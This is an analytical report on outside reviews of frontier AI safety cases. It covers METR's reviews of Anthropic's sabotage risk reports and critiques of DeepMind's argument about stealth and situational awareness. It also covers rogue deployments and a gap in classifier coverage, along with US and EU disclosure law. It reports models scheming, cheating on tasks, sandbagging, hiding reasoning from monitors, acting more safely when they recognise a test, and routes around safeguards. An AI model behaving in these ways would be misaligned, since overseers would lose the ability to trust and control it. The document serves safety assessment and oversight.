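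DeepMind's published case also lacked a hazard analysis. It described three scenarios, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions, but didn't list the hazards with their causes, severity and likelihood or argue that the list was complete. The reviewers therefore developed their own routes to harm. In some, a model, or staff who rely on it too much, gradually weakens safeguards, which a later model could exploit. In others, the model's actions cause harm directly, sometimes because an employee has given it too much access by mistake. For several of these routes, the reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help but were not necessary, which contradicts the first of DeepMind's two main claims. However, the reviewers relied only on brainstorming and public information, so neither they nor their readers can tell whether DeepMind has an internal analysis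 that rules some of these routes out.

DeepMind also extended the case to immediate successors of the tested model within four months, without naming a measurable condition that would end it sooner. Meanwhile, the company was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding people and the models' own surroundings, since customers want those abilities. Each success brings a model closer to the abilities that DeepMind argues it lacks. DeepMind could have named a test score at which the case would no longer apply, and outsiders could then have checked each new model's score against it.

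Finally, nobody outside the company knew what the case was for. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, which suggests it played some part in the release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the reviewers used, describes its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

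### What the reviewers want developers to supply

The team spent much of its effort on material that DeepMind might already have had. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing analysis before spending more time. SCSC also advises reviewers to consider stopping when an early step fails. But a rejection is useful only if the developer responds to it. With no prospect of a response, the reviewers could write either a short report that the case was incomplete or a long one that relied on their own assumptions.

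They collected their requests to developers in an appendix, which comes to roughly the following.

| Subject | What the developer should supply |
|---|---|
| The argument | A structured case, the decision it supports, known doubts, its strongest and weakest parts, and the evidence that would overturn it |
| The system | The exact version, with its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors |
| The deployment | Who will use the system, for which tasks, with how much autonomy and access, and under what oversight |
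| The tests | Their design, prompts and tools, the pass marks and the reasons for them, human comparison scores, measures against sandbagging, and why the results support the claim |
| Engineering records | A hazard log, numerical risk targets, a rating of how critical the system is, a plan that matches tests to safety requirements, and an estimate of the remaining risk with reasons for accepting it |
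| Routes to harm | The developer's own analysis, including routes that don't need the abilities it tested for |
| Validity | How long the case holds, and which changes require a new assessment |
| Access | Ideally a chance to run tests, read transcripts and watch the monitors work; otherwise diagrams, sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were in use |
| Dialogue | Answers to challenges and further information over several rounds |

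They also want the company, rather than named employees, to be the author of any case that supports a deployment, because the company takes responsibility for the decision and criticism of individuals is uncomfortable. If a developer has to keep material secret, it should at least disclose that the material exists and what part it plays in the argument.

Some of these requests would take far more work than others. DeepMind could have stated the purpose, the version, the meaning of severe harm and the scope of the deployment in a page or two, without running new tests, and this would have removed most of the guesswork described above. Numerical risk targets are harder to supply because nobody has records for scheming comparable to those engineers use to estimate how often a valve fails. A developer that supplied such numbers today would mostly be publishing its opinions, though an outsider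 could still check whether the numbers were consistent.

### Whether the review was fair

Barrett and colleagues said they were applying the standards for a safety case that supports a deployment decision, although they didn't know whether Google DeepMind's case did. If the paper was only research, much of their criticism is weaker, because a researcher who proposes a new kind of argument doesn't need to provide a hazard log.

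In the company's later documents, the argument has moved closer to deployment. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeated that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It concluded that the model was below the relevant capability levels, but said that Google had not yet set explicit criteria for accepting risk for those levels. Readers therefore couldn't tell which scores would have affected the release.

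Google issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ten days before the date on the review. The new version made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", which is meant to catch significant risks below the threshold for severe ones. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk, but one that reaches this level needs adequate security. For external and high-risk internal deployment, Google must also judge either that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The two abilities have therefore had a formal role in release decisions since April 2026. The reviewers worked from the older version, and the framework now fits the argument better than it did in 2025.

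Some of their objections would defeat any argument that rests on tests. They note that anyone building a system capable of severe harm typically has to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by observing behaviour alone. They also criticise DeepMind for not proving that there was no sandbagging. Both points may be right, but they concern the kind of evidence, so DeepMind could not have met them by publishing more about its tests. They apply equally to developers that have published no argument.

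The review is also harsher on DeepMind than on companies that disclosed less. The reviewers call the case "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications, attribute its faults to the state of the field and worry that criticism like theirs could discourage others from publishing. DeepMind's disclosure was uneven even for this one model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that lawmakers complained in a letter that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, "minimal" and lacked substantive detail about external evaluations. DeepMind answered that it was meeting its public commitments. Critics could dispute specific claims in the scheming case but could mostly only point to omissions in the model card, so counting faults is a bad way to compare companies.

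DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. Later research addresses the point about tendencies that the reviewers left undeveloped. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more aggressive automated tester. Gemini 3 models showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which typically made them act more safely, so their behaviour in real use could be worse than these rates suggest.

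### The repaired argument

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four new colleagues tried to build a better case on the same foundation. Their worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is about a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software.

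DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It relied on the oversight inside DeepMind, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. The reviewers' threshold of $1 billion was also 100 times the loss RobotCorp could accept. In the new case, harm is unacceptable if it involves a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. The top claim is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing such harm over the next three months.

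The authors then split the claim by route to harm, which DeepMind had not done. They allow 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice and the same for harm that doesn't. They divide the second allowance equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, so each gets 1 in 40,000. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through the agent's direct actions on RobotCorp's own systems. The authors write that they haven't yet divided the scheming allowance between these two routes, but elsewhere they give the software route a limit of 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct actions. Anyone can find this slip with simple arithmetic. DeepMind's case gives no numbers for the risk, so readers can't check it this way.

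For the software route, the new case has three lines of defence: DeepMind's argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, checks on the agent's code before it enters the product, and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The authors plan to drop DeepMind's argument because they consider it flawed and expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

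The outside reviewers have already dropped DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well against an AI system as against human employees, because it has no numbers attached, no measurement bears on it, and "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". Instead, RobotCorp would plant harmful changes in its code and measure what share the checks catch without raising more false alarms than its developers can tolerate. The checks have to withstand an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has studied the whole review process. If RobotCorp changes the model, its tools or its permissions, the agent can only propose code until the company has repeated the assessment.

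This deals with several of the gaps in DeepMind's case, including the definition of harm, the boundary of the system and the expiry condition. The purpose is also clear, because the authors changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the work. The new decision is much easier to support, which was necessary because most of the evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered". The required detection rate is still only a letter, *E*. Until the authors replace it with a number, nobody can tell whether RobotCorp would pass the test by catching half of the planted changes.

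## Outside reviews with unpublished evidence: Anthropic's risk reports

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had to guess its purpose and much of its scope. METR had to guess far less when it reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026, because Anthropic showed it unpublished evidence under a confidentiality agreement and answered METR's questions. METR published detailed reviews, so readers can work out which faults it needed the extra material to find.

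### How METR rates an argument

METR picks out the main claims in a report and rates each one on three scales. The first, "adequacy of information", is mostly about clarity. A claim rates poorly if the company leaves ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more. The second, "analytical rigor", covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is overconfident. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or anywhere else.

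On the first two scales, METR rates a claim as sufficient, as having significant issues, or as having critical issues. A significant issue makes the claim meaningfully uncertain but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion. A critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reports.

Because METR rates these separately, it can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. But the ratings are easy to misread. A claim can be rated "sufficient" for information even if the evidence is weak, as long as the company describes that evidence clearly. And because the definition of a critical issue depends on METR's own view of the conclusion, METR can give a very bad argument something better than the worst rating if it has other reasons to think the conclusion is true.

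### The pilot report of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would help cause a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might have later. The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

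According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions that its judgement depended on and asked the company to confirm each one. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

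The checklist led to the most important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the text and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A public reader couldn't have discovered this, and Anthropic's own staff might not have noticed it if METR hadn't asked.

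METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing any of it down. A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Outsiders could find several of the remaining issues without special access. For example, METR complained that the second claim didn't make clear how complex its "complex" tasks were, and suggested stating how long a task the model would have to do. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if that evidence were wrong.

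METR judged the redactions small and reasonable. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ, and what stage its internal research had reached. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed.

The only cuts that affected METR's assessment were about differences between models. At METR's suggestion, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms. Readers could then see what kind of evidence replaced the cut material, but not the estimate itself. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate.

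### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had seen five redacted passages and the draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

METR mostly approved of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, although one of these was only commercially sensitive. It had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

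Anthropic's private answers were at least as informative. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments. METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that rewarded power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those.

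METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published these answers, so its favourable verdict on the redactions applies only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not to facts that were never in the report.

METR's two major objections were that the alignment tests might be unreliable, because models can recognise that they are being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. On the second point, METR complained of "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic also never indicated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals, so readers can't tell whether the 19 runs in which METR found Opus 4.6 cheating are too many. METR found those runs while measuring the model's abilities, and found only 5 for its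 predecessor, though the comparison wasn't rigorous.

Anyone who read the published report could have raised that objection. Another required only a comparison with the 2025 report, whose conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The 2026 report omitted this condition but still claimed that the model was unlikely to sabotage research at other developers.

Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft. In a second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and raised its rating of the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. In one of the dropped issues, METR had asked Anthropic to specify, ideally in falsifiable form, which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept both major objections and its complaint about falsifiable predictions.

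METR also recommended that someone try to break Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of that system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 26 March, two weeks after the review. An attack like this can disprove claims about safeguards that reviewers could not disprove by reading.

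### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The company concentrated on AI research, which it understands best and treats as an early warning for other fields. Because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

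The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR obtained the questionnaire and found that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have had to choose the same answer. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all 16 participants had put the chance at 45%, so it is very weak support for a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

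Five employees had originally chosen a higher answer. According to Anthropic's system card, which METR quoted in its March review, three of them thought the replacement was likely within three months and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic sent the five direct messages and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

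Four of the five then gave the lowest answer, but the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the person as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered.

METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think this happened, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Also, the follow-up could only lower the number of worried employees, because Anthropic didn't ask the other eleven to reconsider. Some of them may have misread the question too, or might have become more worried on reflection.

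The faults differ in what a reviewer needed to find them.

| Fault | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|
| The survey had only 16 participants | Anthropic's published documents |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research is an early warning for other fields | Anthropic's published documents |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Anthropic's published documents |
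| Five participants changed or clarified their answers after the company contacted them | Anthropic's published documents |
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | The questionnaire |
| The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" | The questionnaire |
| The question allowed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word the risk report left out | The questionnaire |
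| One participant never directly answered | The follow-up record |
| The company might have put pressure on the five | The follow-up record, and ideally the conversations |

A public reader could therefore have found that the argument was weak, but not how weak it was. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample of Anthropic's staff and all of them sincerely said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A reader could also have doubted their judgement, because METR had already published research in which software developers misjudged how much AI affected their work.

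The survey's worst fault was its lowest answer option, which would have made the results weak evidence even if the count had been perfect. Anyone could have found this fault in a blank copy of the questionnaire, and publishing one would have revealed little about how Anthropic builds its models. The missing answer changes the result only from 16 to 15, but a single exception refutes a claim that begins with "none". Anthropic could have prevented that error by publishing how many people gave each answer before and after the follow-up.

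Even under a confidentiality agreement, a reviewer can't check records it hasn't seen. In March, METR wrote of the same survey that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, but noted that it had no detailed description of the follow-up. By May it had better records and could correct the count.

### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion was right but its evidence was inadequate. In its updated review's ratings, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 wasn't close to fully automating AI research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The argument failed between these two claims, where METR was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.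 Progress could then speed up enormously even though Anthropic's claim about full automation remained true.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other results, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. With only the risk report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and rated some issues as critical if the answers weren't good enough.

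Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. Anthropic also couldn't have had the evidence from months of uneventful public use when it decided to release the model. Reviewers of a new model, or of one that a company uses only internally, have to judge the argument without that evidence.

METR published two versions of this review too. In the updated one, it assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it removed both issues, leaving no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. It kept its main criticisms of the reasoning. METR recommended that readers use the original version, which is sensible, because otherwise a developer could remove a fault from the record by promising to correct it.

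Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any redactions in this section. But the section relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. METR did find that the published summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with what the company had shown it, which the public couldn't have checked.

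### Who controls publication

In 2025, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication and made no changes. The two organisations had an informal understanding that Anthropic's role didn't include approving METR's conclusions. For the reviews of March and May 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR described this as part of a pilot and wanted to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

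Anthropic let both reviews appear. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and in May it made no redactions. METR also had permission to mention publicly that it was working on the reviews, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. This protection works only if METR mentions a review and someone remembers to ask about it.

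The May review is good evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic under these terms, since METR published its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. But METR agreed with the main conclusion in all three reviews, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to allow a review that found its models dangerous.

The terms also vary with the type of document. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for that work and says it is funded by donations. But companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and an organisation that studies unreleased models can't easily replace that access if a company withdraws it.

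### A report on four companies

In May 2026, METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment didn't start from any company's argument. Each company gave METR unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

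METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small ones but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

When METR reviews a company's report, it starts with the company's own claims and list of dangers. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR could choose both itself. But its argument also relies partly on unpublished evidence, so readers can't fully check it, as is usually the case with developers' arguments.

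The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they chose which of their unpublished information METR could include and saw a draft a week before publication. Any company could also have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. Readers would find this harder to notice than a veto of a review that METR had already announced, because they wouldn't know which companies to expect in the report.

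METR also marked redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes choices like these partly to its need for good relations with the companies. As a result, readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

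### The August 2026 risk report

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say it relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic still had a veto but made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but no new conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a plan to give independent evaluators more access.

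By November, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's reports, all about sabotage, misalignment or automated research. In May, it noted that it hadn't reviewed the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and lacked the expertise to do so. A favourable review of one section is therefore no reassurance about the others. For example, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards was outside the scope of all five reviews.

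METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on automated research as part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

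METR found one fault only because it could compare Anthropic's public statement with the private version. The public statement said that the acceleration was below the threshold's factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have disclosed this uncertainty in one sentence without revealing any of the data behind it.

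The terms had also moved closer to what METR wanted. Anthropic could redact unpublished information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the results of the larger investigation, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

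The public therefore depends on METR's judgement much more here than it did for Opus 4.6, where the redacted passages barely mattered. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently, but they can't examine it.

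## What developers may withhold and who may see it

Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence because it could help competitors. Developers also withhold information to prevent misuse of their models, protect their own security, and avoid spoiling test questions. These can all be good reasons to withhold evidence, but they often don't justify withholding the claim it supports or the reasoning that connects the two.

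An attacker learns nothing useful from the claim that novices can't make a certain agent with a model's help. The reasoning behind the claim is more sensitive, because the developer may argue that novices get stuck at a particular step, which an attacker would like to know. The developer can still publish the argument without naming the step. The evidence might include transcripts in which an expert gets past that step, and those have to stay secret.

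Security is the reason most likely to justify withholding a safety argument's reasoning as well as its details. Suppose a company argues that it would notice a model copying itself because its monitors watch certain kinds of network traffic. If it published the details, an intruder would know which traffic to avoid, and so might a later model trained on the published text. Even a claim can be dangerous if it admits a weakness. If a company announces "our classifiers don't cover contractors" before fixing the problem, attackers learn that they can avoid the classifiers by getting hired as contractors. That risk justifies delaying publication, but the danger mostly ends once the company has fixed the problem.

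Trade secrets are usually in the evidence, such as how much computing power a company uses or how it filters its data. Automated research is an exception, because the safety claim is about how fast a company improves its models, which its competitors also want to know. The worry about spoiled tests is the narrowest of the four, since it covers only the test questions and answers.

### Publishing the claims and hiding the argument

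GSN lets an author keep part of an argument private. The author divides the argument into modules, marks some elements of each module as public, and publishes only those as the module's interface. An interface contains the claims that the module supports, the claims it needs another module to support, and the context in which they hold. SCSC suggests this method for protecting intellectual property, hiding complexity, and stopping other authors from relying on parts that may change. The author can also rename an element so that its label doesn't reveal how the hidden argument is organised.

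SCSC has authors make four checks to join two modules. For example, a developer's main argument might need the claim that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, whoever makes them. A separate module offers the claim that the classifiers block 99% of such requests through the public app. The first check is whether the offered claim matches the one needed, and here it seems to. The second is whether the contexts are compatible, and they aren't, because the app is only one way to reach the model. In SCSC's own example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week but the other supports it only from Monday to Friday, so the join is invalid however good the weekday evidence is.

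The third check is whether everything one module cites from another is in that other module. The fourth is whether the supporting claims are enough to establish the claim they support. In the imaginary case, the developer would have to find further claims about contractors, staff and business customers.

An outsider can do much of this from the interfaces alone, without learning how a classifier works. But the outsider can't check whether the hidden argument supports the 99%, or whether the author has listed every condition. SCSC leaves the accuracy of the interface to the module's author. It also calls the recording of context "perhaps the most critical aspect" of using modules. Its example of a condition that is easy to miss is that the test computer's processor may run at a different speed from the one in the finished product. If the author forgets a condition like this, the interface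 will still look consistent.

Readers who see only the modules' interfaces can also miss circular reasoning. SCSC allows two modules to support each other in separate branches of the argument. Suppose a developer's monitoring module assumes that the model doesn't hide its reasoning, and its alignment module relies on the monitors having found nothing suspicious. Readers can see that each module needs the other, but they can't tell whether any claims depend on each other in a circle. The developer could settle this by publishing which claims from the other module each public claim depends on, and still keep the rest private.

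A redacted risk report shows readers part of a safety argument, but nobody designed that part to be used without the rest. Conditions that readers need may be missing because the company removed them or because the report's authors never thought of them.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic missed a condition of this kind in 2026. Its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one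 of the vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the unprotected conversations. An auditor reading the entire log would have found nothing wrong, because it contained only the traffic that the safeguards covered.

Afterwards, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent through the platforms during the gap. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world. It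 also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

The conclusion about real-world risk depends on how many harmful transcripts the scan missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges wouldn't measure this precisely enough. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% could still be harmful at 95% confidence, which is 133,000 out of 133 million. It would be better for developers to plant known harmful conversations in the data and publish the share that the scan catches, since this figure wouldn't help an attacker.

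Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic couldn't have disclosed a gap that nobody writing the report had thought to look for, but it could have published a list of every route by which people reach its models. The list would give the approximate number of users on each route, who vets them, whether the classifiers run and whether the company keeps logs. To fill in the entry for the feedback platforms, someone at Anthropic would have had to find out whether the classifiers ran there. If the list had omitted the platforms, a reader could have asked about them, since AI companies are widely known to pay people to converse with their models.

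A plain claim would have helped too. If Anthropic had published the sentence "our classifiers check every conversation with these models", any of the 50,000 contractors could have refuted it by getting one answer that the public version blocks, provided they knew of the claim and felt free to report what they saw. But the contractors most likely to request such an answer were those hired to provoke harmful ones, and they might have assumed that Anthropic had turned the classifiers off on purpose.

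An overall coverage figure would have been useless. If the models had handled 50 billion exchanges in those eleven months (an invented number), the unprotected ones would have been about 0.27% of the total, and a company that rounded to the nearest percent would have reported 100% coverage.

The most direct check is to send a harmless test message, one that the classifiers should block, through every route each week and publish which routes blocked it. This would have exposed the gap within days without revealing anything about how the company's classifiers work. But it only covers routes that the company knows about, and no list of approved routes would have included the one Anthropic discovered in April 2026. An outside tip led the company to find that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Those models included Mythos Preview, one of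 the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

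The legislature didn't specify how detailed a summary has to be. A company could arguably comply by making claims that nobody could refute without more information, for example that it had tested the model for biological, cyber and control risks, found all of them acceptable and used no outside evaluators.

The rules on redaction are stricter. A company may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the uncut text for five years. But this duty applies only to material that a company removes from a document, so the company owes no explanation for facts it never put in its summary. The vague word "summaries" therefore leaves more room for secrecy than the list of permitted redactions does.

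Some information goes only to the state. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff with a specific need may read them. Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers often hold other companies' information under confidentiality agreements, so they may have to choose between breaking an agreement and giving the state an incomplete summary.

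Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the state may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

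Under the act's wording, Anthropic's classifier gap doesn't look like a critical safety incident. The definition covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or losing control of a model, if someone is hurt as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A safeguard that was off for eleven months without known harm fits none of these. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a company made in good faith and with good reason, so an honest mistake in a risk report can be lawful.

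An audit might have caught such a mistake. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysed the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030. The signed act does not require these audits. It requires companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and a company can comply by saying that it hardly uses them.

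The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their testing procedures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement gave developers 72 hours to report incidents and created a state office to oversee developers. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

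The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the most detail, but mainly for the regulator. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a measure that requires signatories to define tiers of risk that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached, whereas California only requires companies to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the EU code must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge for themselves what a score means.

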